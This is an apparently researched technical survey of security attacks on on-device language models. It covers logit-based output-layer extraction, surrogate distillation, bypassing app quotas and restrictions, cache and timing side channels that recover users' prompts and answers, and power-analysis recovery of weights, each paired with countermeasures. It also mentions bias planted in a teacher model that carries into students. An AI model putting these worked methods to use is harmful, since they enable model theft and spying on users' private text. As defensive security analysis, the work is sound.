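A company that runs its model on a server can charge for each query, limit the query rate, and watch for suspicious patterns. It loses all three controls when the model runs offline on someone else's phone, and the phone's owner pays only for the electricity to query it.

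*How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers on small devices can make few queries, because each answer takes time and energy and the interface may impose limits. A rough calculation suggests that this matters little to a patient attacker who owns the phone. At 20 tokens a second, a phone writes a 200-token answer in 10 seconds, so it can produce 1,000 answers in under three hours and 100,000 in about 12 days. Heat would slow it down, but the owner could use several phones. The assumption fits a malicious app better, since its constant queries would drain the battery and might attract attention.

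The company also can't inspect queries that never leave the device, though this loss may be small because detection is unreliable even on servers. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors recognised QEDKS's generated questions but could barely distinguish SeqKD's queries from ordinary use.

A developer could build a quota into the app instead, but the device's owner controls the app's code. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and got around at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). Some restrictions limited the number or length of queries, and others covered topics, harmful content or the app's hidden instructions. Of the 115 apps that used payments to limit queries, they got 95 to answer without payment. Some of these apps counted queries on the phone, where a user can alter the count, and others issued new guest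 credentials to anyone who asked. Of the 68 apps that limited prompt length, 63 did not enforce the limit when a script contacted the server directly.

Ibrahim and colleagues then automated the search. Their tool examined 2,950 apps and wrote working scripts that gave unrestricted access to the models behind 120 of them. Most of the apps in the study call models on remote servers, so the results show how easily someone can get free bulk access to a cloud model. They don't measure extraction from a phone, although a quota in an on-device app would have the same weakness.

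The main obstacle for the owner is that the interface may return only text, not logits. Open programs such as llama.cpp give the logits to whoever runs them, but that person usually has the weights too. Logits matter most when a device protects the weights but still lets other software read the logits, for instance because an ordinary app chooses the next token.

### Recovering the output layer from logits

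Two research groups independently found that logits reveal the output layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models, with OpenAI's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Finlayson and colleagues published their finding in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

The method uses the equation z = Wh. The hidden state h has d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension, so W has d columns. The attacker sends n prompts and writes the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden state, so

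Q = WH,

where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of Q is at most d, however many prompts the attacker sends. With enough varied prompts it normally reaches d, and the attacker learns the hidden dimension by counting.

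For example, take a vocabulary of four tokens and d = 2. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Logit, prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Logit, prompt 3, h = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −5 |

The third set of logits is twice the second minus the first, and the logits from any further prompt would also be a linear combination of the first two sets. The attacker concludes that d = 2 and keeps the first two sets as an estimate W̃, with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (3, −1). This estimate equals WG, where G is the invertible matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. Its rows differ from those of W, but the relations between tokens are the same. In both matrices, the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B,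 and the row for D is twice A's minus B's.

No number of further queries would reveal G, because a model with output layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces the same logits (WG · G⁻¹h = Wh).

Real logits contain small numerical errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, Q = UΣVᵀ. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the data extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first d are large and the rest are close to zero, so d is the number of values before the sharp drop. Keeping the first d directions gives UΣ = QV = WHV, which is again W times an unknown d × d matrix, G = HV.

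An attacker can reduce the ambiguity further because most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the output layer. This places all hidden states on a sphere and all logit vectors on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) fitted this ellipsoid for a toy model with d = 64 and recovered W almost perfectly, up to a rotation or reflection.

### Attacks on commercial models and the response

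OpenAI's interface didn't return all the logits. It gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias B to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that was originally the most likely. If y is a reported log probability, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

because the two log probabilities differ from their logits by the same amount, which cancels. With B = 50, a lifted token at −0.1 and R at −42.1, the token's ordinary logit is 8 below R's. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the whole logit vector for one prompt.

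The attack recovered the output layers of two older OpenAI models. Ada's took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4, while babbage's took fewer than 40 million and cost $12. Their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800, and withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,096.

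OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other measures, Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing any query that combines a bias with log probabilities, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities doesn't fully prevent the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed reveals the logit. The best such method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the probabilities were visible. On a phone that allowed biases, the extra queries would take only time.

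The output layer also makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models on which Carlini and colleagues tested the method, the output layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Llama 3.2 1B has an output layer of almost the same size, which is roughly a fifth of the model.

The layers below are much harder to recover. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to these layers. Khilar explains one reason for the difficulty with a toy model whose inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions. In one of its weight matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights can change without affecting any output, so no query can determine them. Real models are more complex, and research on them continues, including *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), on the feed-forward layers.

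A recovered output layer could help an attacker who already has a closely related model. For example, the attacker could recover Gemini Nano's output layer from its logits, then check whether multiplying Gemma's output layer by some matrix G reproduces it. A good fit would suggest that Google had left this layer nearly unchanged between the two models.

### What quantisation changes

Rounding the weights doesn't stop the recovery of W. If the device computes with a rounded matrix Ŵ and a rounded hidden state ĥ, the logits are Ŵĥ, and stacking them still gives a matrix of rank at most d. The attacker then recovers Ŵ, the matrix the device uses, up to the same unknown G.

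Rounding the logits themselves adds errors, but those errors have to be large to hide d. Khilar added random noise to the toy model's logits and could still recover the correct dimension even when the noise was about as large as the logits. The error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise. Rounding errors aren't random, so these results are only a guide to how a phone with coarsely rounded logits would behave.

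In principle, quantisation could help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that only one of the matrices WG should consist entirely of properly rounded values, which would settle the ambiguity. Finding that matrix is hard in general, and they left it to future work. In the toy case above, rounding also can't distinguish W from W̃, because both consist of small integers, but a real output layer has many thousands of rows, which would rule out far more candidates.

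The best direct evidence on imitation through text comes from Ding and colleagues. They trained surrogates based on Qwen3 1.7B to imitate a victim model, the open model Qwen2.5 7B with its weights reduced to 4 bits. Each surrogate learned from 1,000 queries. They also tested CLIQ, a way of choosing questions that avoids near-duplicates by sorting a large set of instructions into groups by meaning and having a language model write new questions for each group.

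| Model | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Victim, 4-bit | 84.22 |
| Surrogate before training, 8-bit | 81.40 |
| Surrogate trained with ordinary questions | 83.75 |
| Surrogate trained with CLIQ | 84.35 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that quantisation doesn't prevent extraction. That is probably right, since 4-bit rounding lowered the victim's own score only from 84.51 to 84.27 in a separate test, and a victim whose answers barely change should be almost as useful for training a surrogate. But the experiment is weak evidence. The untrained surrogate already scored within three points of the victim. The victim's score of 84 also implies that answers were compared with reference answers, because a victim compared with itself would score 100. The scores therefore measure answer quality more than agreement with the victim. Another table in the same paper lists a score of 77.97 for the surrogate trained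 with ordinary questions, which would make CLIQ's advantage ten times larger.

A better test would run the same attack on one victim model at 16, 8 and 4 bits and change nothing else. Most of Ding and colleagues' comparisons between 8 and 4 bits vary the precision of the surrogate instead. Developers might also use quantisation as a defence. *DivQAT* (2025) changes quantisation-aware training to make a model harder to imitate, but its experiments are on image classifiers.

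### Distilled models and their teachers

A company that distills a closed model and puts the student on phones also reveals information about the teacher. On familiar kinds of text, the student's logits approximate the teacher's relative scores for possible next words, including the second and third most likely. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the effectiveness of distillation from logits to this information about tokens other than the chosen one.

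A student can also inherit its teacher's faults. In the experiments in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers planted a bias in a teacher and then found it in the student. The student showed the bias somewhat more often when it learned from the teacher's 128 highest logits than when it learned from text, by 4.2% in one type of test. Someone who studies a student on a phone may therefore find weaknesses worth trying on the teacher without first querying the teacher.

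Other traits don't carry over reliably. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that surrogates trained on a medical model's answers to harmless questions lost its safety training. So if a surrogate complies with a dangerous request, that is poor evidence that the original model would.

A student model distilled from a teacher's outputs does not reveal the teacher's weights. Recovering the student's output layer reveals the student's hidden dimension, which can be quite different from the teacher's. Many different teachers could have produced the same student, because distillation matches only outputs. The student's vocabulary may indicate the teacher's, because distillation from probabilities is simplest when both models use the same one.

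If Apple did distill its on-device models from Gemini, as *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* claims, anyone with a suitable iPhone can query a model derived from Gemini without Google's limits. A surrogate trained on those answers would be limited by what the Apple model's 3 or 20 billion weights retained. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues compared distilled victim models with others, so their results don't show how much a second round of distillation loses.

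### The baseline for every defence

Protected hardware can keep a model's weights secret, but the user must still receive its answers, and anyone who receives them can train another model on them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks that query access alone is enough to approximate or partly reconstruct a model. At best, therefore, protecting the weights limits an attacker to what they can learn by querying the model.

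Copying a model through queries alone gives researchers a baseline for judging defences that disguise the weights stored outside protected hardware. Suppose this method produces a copy that agrees with the original on 60% of test prompts. If an attacker who also uses the disguised weights reaches 62%, those weights reveal very little. If that attacker reaches 85%, the disguise has largely failed. The comparison is fair only if both attackers have the same number of queries, the same starting model and a good training method.

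A developer can try to lower the baseline by altering the answers so that a surrogate learns less from them. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, this time with Qwen models. One, ADS, weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD. Another, Trace Rewriting, caused a more consistent but modest loss. On a phone, the code that alters the answers would also need protection, because the owner could otherwise switch it off.

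A public model closely related to the target has a high baseline rate of agreement with it. Gemma probably agrees with Gemini Nano on many prompts before any training on Nano's answers, and sealing Nano's weights in hardware wouldn't change that.

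## Inferring text from cache activity and timing

Phones and computers stop one app from reading another's memory, but the apps still share the processor's caches. A malicious app can time its own memory accesses to work out which addresses another program has recently used. Unlike LeftoverLocals, which exposed the data itself, a cache attack exposes only these addresses. They can still reveal the user's text, because a language model reads some addresses only for particular tokens.

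### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. A read is fast if the data is in the cache (a hit) and slow if the processor has to fetch it from main memory (a miss). In *Spill The Beans* (2025), Adiletta and Sunar measured about 100 processor cycles for a hit and 370 for a miss.

Flush+Reload works when the attacker and the victim use the same physical copy of some data. This is common because operating systems save memory by keeping one copy of a file that several programs have open. Some systems also merge identical blocks of memory from different programs, which is called page deduplication. The attacker removes a line of the shared data from the cache, waits briefly, and reads it again. A fast read means another program has used that line in the meantime.

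Prime+Probe doesn't need shared data. A cache's slots are grouped into sets, and each memory address can use only one set. The attacker fills a set with their own data, waits, and then reads it again. A slow read means another program has pushed some of that data out by using the same set. This is less precise than Flush+Reload because many addresses use each set. In a cache with 64 sets and 64-byte lines, for example, addresses 4,096 bytes apart can share a set, so the attacker can't tell them apart.

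### The embedding lookup

A language model begins processing a token by looking up its row in the embedding table. The position of the row follows from the token's number:

row address = start of table + token number × row length.

If the embedding table starts at byte 1,000,000 and each row takes 2,000 bytes, the row for token 300 starts at byte 1,600,000. A cache hit there suggests that the model has just processed token 300. GGUF files record where the table starts and how long it is, so an attacker can calculate the address for every token. The model also takes each token it generates as input, so the lookups reveal both the prompt and the answer.

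Adiletta and Sunar used Flush+Reload to watch these rows while the model ran on an Nvidia graphics card. They suspect that the card's memory system keeps a synchronised copy of the table in ordinary memory, where the spying program can monitor it. The program checked a list of tokens in rotation. A longer list covered more of the vocabulary, but the program checked each token less often, so a row could leave the cache between checks. A list of about 200 tokens worked best, out of a vocabulary of up to 128,000.

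This method recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text from a single run. It recovered 80–90% of an API key, a random code that gives a program access to an online service. Random codes are easier to recover because they contain only a few kinds of characters, which the tokenizer splits into a limited range of tokens. In a simulation with random keys, the 250 most common tokens covered 86% of a key on average but covered the whole key only 1.4% of the time. With 1,250 tokens, the chance of covering the whole key rose to 83%. An attacker might get several attempts, because a model may repeat the key when a user asks it to write and then revise a program.

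Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored the whole vocabulary at once by dividing it among several threads. Their spying program needs no special privileges, but it must be able to read the model file or rely on page deduplication. The attack also works only if the CPU performs the lookup, as it does by default in most of the programs they tested, even when a GPU does the rest.

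The resulting list of tokens has gaps and false hits. To repair it, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on artificial examples with missing and extra tokens. This model learned to fill the gaps and to use timing to discard false hits. In one test, the model under attack produced about 100 tokens a second at regular intervals, while false hits came at random times. Because the training examples were artificial, the attacker doesn't need any recordings from the victim's computer.

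Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes their tokens together, so the attacker sees them out of order. The attacker might see "dog", "chased" and "cat" without knowing which animal chased the other. A second language model puts the tokens in order, using the recovered answer as context.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on five models with about 3 to 10 billion weights, running in llama.cpp on an Intel desktop computer. On average, the recovered answers had a character-level similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and the recovered prompts had 82.7%. For long prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, the similarity was only 32–34%.

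The researchers also report that 99.9% of the prompt reconstructions succeeded, but this figure is less informative. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was close enough to the original, with a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. In a separate test, the second language model succeeded 95.8% of the time when given only the victim's answer, compared with 99.7% when it had the cache data from the prompt. The cache data made a larger difference to character-level similarity, which rose from 55% to 76%.

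Compression doesn't remove this leak, because a quantised embedding table still has one row for each token. In Llama 3.2 1B, a row takes 4,096 bytes at 16 bits per number. At 4 bits, with a scale for every 32 numbers, it takes about 1,150 bytes, or 18 cache lines of 64 bytes. Gao and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's BitNet, a program for running models with weights of less than 2 bits. In a test of 20 samples, the reconstructed answers were on average at least 96% similar in meaning to the originals.

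### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward networks into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. This saves computation, but the text then determines which parts of the model run. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this leak mainly in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model with 16.4 billion weights. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 64 experts and uses six for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so even one layer's choice can narrow down the token considerably.

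The prompt leaks less information than the answer. The program processes the prompt's tokens in groups, one for each expert, so an attacker can learn how many tokens each expert received but not which ones. While the model decodes the answer, the attacker can see which experts it used for each token.

Ding, Xu and colleagues first recorded the experts' activity directly to check how strongly it depended on the text. Activity in 353 of the model's 1,664 experts differed clearly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 experts differed between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer. Similar subjects are therefore harder, though not impossible, to distinguish.

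The researchers then observed the experts from another program. On an AMD processor, they measured how long each expert ran by watching the caches fill up, and used shared memory pages to see which experts the model had just loaded. On an Nvidia graphics card, they used the performance counters, which measure the card's workload, and the cache that the card uses to translate memory addresses. Neighbouring experts partly shared entries in the translation cache, which caused a 3.4% error rate in identifying experts.

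These are profiling attacks, in which the attacker trains a second model on which experts the language model used for known text. Ding, Xu and colleagues report 99.8% success in inferring private details from healthcare prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing answers. In the healthcare test, the records were synthetic and the attacker's model chose among known options, such as 116 illnesses. Recovering an unexpected detail from a real conversation would be harder.

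Quantisation leaves the routing in place, but rounding could change which expert the model selects when scores are close. An attacker would therefore get the best results by training on the same compressed version that the victim uses. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced also uses experts, but it selects them for a whole prompt instead of for each token. That would reveal less about individual words, although the selected experts might still indicate the prompt's subject.

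### Converting tokens back to text

After a model chooses a token, the program converts the token's number back into text using another table, whose entries normally stay in the same place while the program runs. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) targets this step because it usually happens on the main processor, even when the whole model runs on a graphics card. The attack doesn't require access to the model file, and the model doesn't have to be a mixture-of-experts model.

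The attacker can't use Flush+Reload on the table because each program has its own copy. However, programs often share the library code that reads the table. Weiss and colleagues use Flush+Reload on this code to detect when a token is about to be converted. They then use Prime+Probe on L1, the processor's smallest cache, to see which part of the table the program reads. In a test of 1.2 million calls to the conversion code, Flush+Reload detected 97.7% with no false alarms.

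The second step is much less precise. The L1 cache has only 64 sets, so in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an average of 2,000 tokens share each set. The researchers correctly identified tokens from individual measurements less than 1% of the time. They therefore grouped tokens with similar measurements into 64 clusters and gave each cluster a symbol. A language model then translated the sequence of symbols into text, using the surrounding words to choose among the possible tokens.

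To train this system, the attacker must first send requests to the same running model and record the cache activity while it answers. Weiss and colleagues needed about 250 specially designed requests, which took six minutes. Ordinary questions would attract less attention, but the attacker would need about 7,650 of them and three hours.

The attack also requires simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once. The spying program runs as one thread and the victim as the other, so they share the L1 cache. Many Intel laptops and desktops have this feature on by default.

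The researchers tested the attack on an Intel laptop and an Intel desktop. In general conversations, 57–87% of the reconstructed answers counted as successful, depending on the computer, the software and the model. Results were worse for Llama 3 than for Phi-3-mini, whose vocabulary is a quarter of the size. Gemma 4 would probably be harder still to attack, because its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens would put about 4,100 in each set.

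These success rates come from a generous test, which counted a reconstruction as successful if a language model rated it as revealing something meaningful about the original, even if it was partial or noisy. One reconstruction that passed had turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. In general conversations, fewer than 1% of the reconstructed full answers matched the originals exactly.

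Most of the tests were also easier than a real attack. Weiss and colleagues recorded the cache activity for each token separately and combined the recordings to match existing texts. When they attacked a live system, the AI assistant OpenClaw running Phi-3-mini, the success rate for the opening part of an answer was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. On a newer Intel laptop, controlled tests gave 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3.

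### Whether the attacks would work on phones

The four attacks described so far ran on laptops, desktops or workstations with Intel or AMD-type processors. Phones mostly use Arm processors, and phone cores generally run only one thread at a time, so a spying app couldn't share an L1 cache with the model in the way the detokeniser attack requires. Weiss and colleagues considered the larger cache that all cores share but found it too slow to search in the time available.

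Flush+Reload on the embedding table has a different problem. Apps can't normally open each other's downloaded models, so the attacker would need the phone to merge identical memory pages. The experiments also relied on an Intel and AMD processor instruction that removes data from the cache. Arm has similar instructions, but the operating system can stop ordinary apps from using them.

However, the main processor and GPU in a phone share memory and often a cache, unlike those in most desktop computers with separate graphics cards. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) used this kind of shared cache to spy on language models on Apple's M1, an Arm-based chip for computers and tablets. Their spying program runs on the main processor without special privileges, while the victim's model runs on the GPU.

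On the M1, data that the GPU reads goes into the shared cache, but data that the main processor reads goes into the processor's own caches first and reaches the shared cache only when newer data pushes it out. A spying program using Prime+Probe therefore has to overfill the processor's own caches until its data spills into the shared one. Apple doesn't publish how the M1 assigns addresses to cache sets, so Xu, Roy and colleagues first had to work out the mapping. Earlier attacks on Apple chips had measured only how much of the shared cache was in use, whereas this attack could observe individual sets.

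In tests on TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, two small open models, the attack identified keywords in the prompts with up to 94.8% accuracy and tokens in the answers with up to 88.9%. These are the best results, not averages, but they show that using Arm hardware and a GPU doesn't prevent cache attacks on a language model.

| Attack | Main requirements | Hardware tested | Main obstacle on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
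| Embedding lookup (Adiletta and Sunar; Gao and colleagues) | A shared copy of the embedding table | Computers with Intel-type processors and Nvidia GPUs | Apps can't normally open each other's model files |
| Expert routing (Ding, Xu and colleagues) | A mixture-of-experts model; a shared core and memory pages, or access to GPU activity | AMD processor, Nvidia GPU | The methods depend on features of desktop systems |
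| Detokeniser (Weiss and colleagues) | Two threads on one core; shared library code | Intel processors | Phone cores generally run one thread at a time |
| Shared cache (Xu, Roy and colleagues) | A cache shared by the processor and GPU | Apple M1 | The attacker must work out how the phone's cache assigns addresses |

The shared-cache attack is the most likely of these to work on a phone, but none of the experiments tested it on a phone. An attacker would have to study each chip design separately. The phone might run the model on its NPU, the processor built for neural networks, and the M1 results don't show whether NPU activity would leave the same traces. Phones also often suspend apps that aren't on the screen, which could stop a spying app from measuring while the user types into another app.

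Gemma 4's small models might give such an app more to observe, because reads from their per-layer lookup tables also depend on the text. These extra reads could help an attacker distinguish tokens that look alike in the embedding lookup.

### What timing reveals locally

An attacker can learn something about a conversation just from how long each stage takes. Prefill, for example, takes longer for longer prompts. If a phone processes 500 prompt tokens a second, a 100-token question takes 0.2 seconds and a 1,000-token document takes 2 seconds. Very long prompts take disproportionately longer because the attention layers compare each position with all the earlier ones.

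A local attacker could observe this through cache activity. Gao and colleagues' program detects a dense burst of lookups during prefill, then more widely spaced ones as the model writes its answer. They use the change to separate the prompt from the answer but don't test how accurately it reveals the prompt's length. A length estimate would be misleading if the inference program reused its key-value cache from earlier in the conversation, because prefill would then cover only the new text.

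Reusing this cache can also leak information if several people or apps share it. A prompt that begins like an earlier one is processed faster, so an attacker can send a guess and see whether the model responds unusually quickly. According to Adiletta and Sunar, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used these timing differences in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* to reconstruct private prompts on language-model services. A phone's built-in model would be open to this attack only if it reused stored results from one app when answering another.

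Speculative decoding also makes the timing of an answer depend on its content. A draft model proposes tokens, and the main model checks them. After "the president", the draft model might propose "of the United States". If the main model accepts all four tokens, it can add one of its own, producing five in a single step. If the next word is an unusual name, the main model may reject the whole draft and produce only one token. The number of tokens produced in each step therefore reflects how predictable that part of the text is.

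Speculative decoding could also interfere with the cache attacks. The main model has to look up every drafted token to check it, including those it rejects, so an attacker watching the embedding table would see words that never appear in the answer. The regular timing that Gao and colleagues use to filter out errors would also disappear. The detokeniser attack should be less affected because a program needs to convert only the accepted tokens into text.

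### What timing reveals over a network

In most published timing attacks on language models, an attacker watches the network traffic between a user and a remote service. Encryption hides the words but not the packets' timing or size. If the service streams its answer, each packet can reveal how many tokens the model produced in one step.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes results from an attack on speculative decoding that uses this information. The attacker tried to identify which of 50 known prompts the user had sent. At a low temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, the attacker was right 78–100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding. At a higher temperature, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing. Recognising a prompt from a known list is much easier than reconstructing an unknown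 one. The attack could also extract confidential text, at more than 25 tokens a second, from a database that some systems use to draft tokens.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or used packet sizes and timing to identify the topic of a conversation. They tested 28 language models and often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of relevant conversations the attack finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. They also report high precision when only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. High precision is hard to achieve at that ratio because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations would raise about 100 false alarms for every conversation on the topic.

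Neither attack works on a model that runs entirely offline, because such a model sends no packets. Both could apply if a phone passed a difficult request to a remote model, or if someone ran a model on a small board at home and used it from other devices over Wi-Fi.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The most thorough defence is to make the program read the same addresses for every token. For the embedding lookup, it could read the whole table and keep only the row it needs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the table is as large as the output layer, so reading all of it for each new token would take roughly as long as running that layer, about 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. The prompt would need less time per token, because the program could look up all its tokens in one pass through the table.

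The same approach would add less overhead for the table that converts tokens back to text, which takes up only about 4 MB for 128,256 tokens at 32 bytes per entry. The approach would be impractical for expert routing, because running all 64 experts instead of six would increase their computation more than tenfold and defeat the purpose of having experts.

A program can also move the embedding lookup to the GPU. Gao and colleagues could not attack one program, Hugging Face's Transformers, when it did the lookup on a separate graphics card. That result is less reassuring for phones, where the GPU may share a cache with the main processor, as it does on the M1.

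Giving each program its own copy of the model prevents Flush+Reload on the file, unless the operating system merges the copies through page deduplication. Gao and colleagues report that separate copies in llama.cpp made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more were running. They prefer access controls that let only approved programs share the model's memory.

Separate copies of the library code would make the detokeniser attack harder, because the attacker would lose the signal that a token is about to be converted. But they would use more memory, and developers would have to update every copy to fix a bug. Programs can also make the attacker's training data useless by periodically rearranging the conversion table or restarting. An attacker can collect new data in about six minutes, though, so a program would have to do this often, and each restart means loading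 the model again.

Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks the L1 part of the attack completely. Weiss and colleagues put the performance loss at 25–35% on processors that have the feature. Another option is to reserve part of the cache for the model, but Intel's consumer processors generally don't support this for the largest cache.

Timing attacks call for different measures. A service can pad its packets to a fixed size, which uses more data, or send several tokens together, which makes the text appear less smoothly. A program could also delay the start of each answer, for example until the next full second. An observer would then learn only a range of possible prompt lengths, and the user would wait an extra half-second on average. Padding the response doesn't hide the model's cache activity, so it works better against network observers than against a spying app.

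An operating system can also give apps less precise clocks. Adiletta and Sunar measured a difference of 270 cycles between a cache hit and a miss, or about 90 nanoseconds at 3 GHz, which a clock that advances once every microsecond would usually not register. Less precise clocks can inconvenience apps that need accurate timing, and attackers may find substitutes, such as a second thread that counts continuously. On the M1, Xu, Roy and colleagues had no reliable way to time memory accesses from the GPU but could still time them from the main processor. Coarser clocks also do little against prefill timing attacks, where a difference of a tenth of a second can be enough.

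## Recovering weights from power use and electromagnetic emissions

Physical measurements matter most when a device keeps its weights in protected hardware, where an attacker can't copy them directly. The processor still multiplies by the real weights, and the power it uses depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who knows the number a weight is multiplied by, such as a value from the model's input, can use these differences in power to work out the weight.

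### Why computation leaks

A chip stores each bit as a voltage. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 draws a little charge from the power supply, while leaving it unchanged draws almost none. The moving charge also creates a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. A measurement of the power or the field is therefore a noisy total of the bits that change at that moment.

Attackers usually predict this total from the Hamming weight or the Hamming distance. The Hamming weight of a number is how many 1 bits it contains. It suits a data bus, the wires that carry numbers around the chip, if the chip resets the wires to 0 before each transfer. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many of their bits differ. It suits a register, a storage slot inside the processor, when a new number overwrites an old one. For example, overwriting 0110 with 0101 changes two bits.

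### Correlation power analysis

Correlation power analysis tests every possible value of a secret weight against the measurements. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For a candidate weight w and a known input xᵢ, the attacker calculates the product and counts its 1 bits, which gives the prediction pᵢ = HW(w · xᵢ). If tᵢ is the reading at a particular moment in trace i, the Pearson correlation between predictions and readings is

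ρ = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² ),

where p̄ and t̄ are the averages. The value is 1 if the readings rise exactly in line with the predictions and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The formula ignores scale and offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit takes or how much the rest of the chip uses.

Suppose a secret 4-bit weight is 10, and the candidates are 0 to 15. Multiplying the weight by the known inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives 10, 30, 50 and 70, which contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 one-bits. If the chip uses 10 units of power plus 2 for each one-bit, the readings without noise are 14, 18, 16 and 16. The table compares these readings with the predictions for every candidate. A dash means that a candidate's predictions are all the same, so the correlation is undefined.

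| Candidates | Predicted 1 bits for inputs 1, 3, 5, 7 | ρ after two inputs | ρ after three | ρ after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | – | – |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 3, 6, 12 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **5, 10** | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 14 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 3, 2, 5, 4 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 13 | 3, 4, 2, 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
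| 15 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | – | – | – |

After two inputs, eight candidates tie for the top score. The third input leaves only 5 and 10 tied for first, and the fourth widens their lead. No further input can distinguish them, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place to the left.

The attacker can break this tie by targeting the next step, in which the device adds the product to a running sum. If the sum is already 3, the results for candidate 10 are 13, 33, 53 and 73, which have 3, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits. For candidate 5 they are 8, 18, 28 and 38, which have 1, 2, 3 and 3. The correlation is again 1 for the true weight, 10, but drops to 0.43 for 5.

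Similar ties occur in real attacks. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a floating-point weight of 1.43. In the early stages, the wrong values hardest to distinguish from it included its negative and half, a quarter and an eighth of it. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so most of the bits in the product stay the same.

Real readings are also noisy. In that experiment, the noise at one of the best measuring points was two to three times as large as the effect of one more bit being set to 1. Averaging over many traces solves this, but the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation, so halving the correlation means recording about four times as many traces.

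### Testing whether a device leaks

Before searching for a weight, an attacker can check whether the traces depend on it at all. The usual method is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). The attacker records one set of traces with the weight fixed and another with the weight changing at random, while keeping everything else the same. At each moment in the traces, the attacker then calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ ),

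where m is the average reading in each set, s the standard deviation and n the number of traces. Researchers conventionally treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of leakage. If the averages differ by 0.05 and both standard deviations are 1, for example, 10,000 traces in each set give t = 3.5, while 40,000 give 7.1.

The test requires control over the weights, so an attacker has to run it on a reference device. It shows where to hold the probe and which part of the trace to examine. But a high value shows only that the weight affects the readings, not that anyone could recover the weight from them.

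### Microcontrollers

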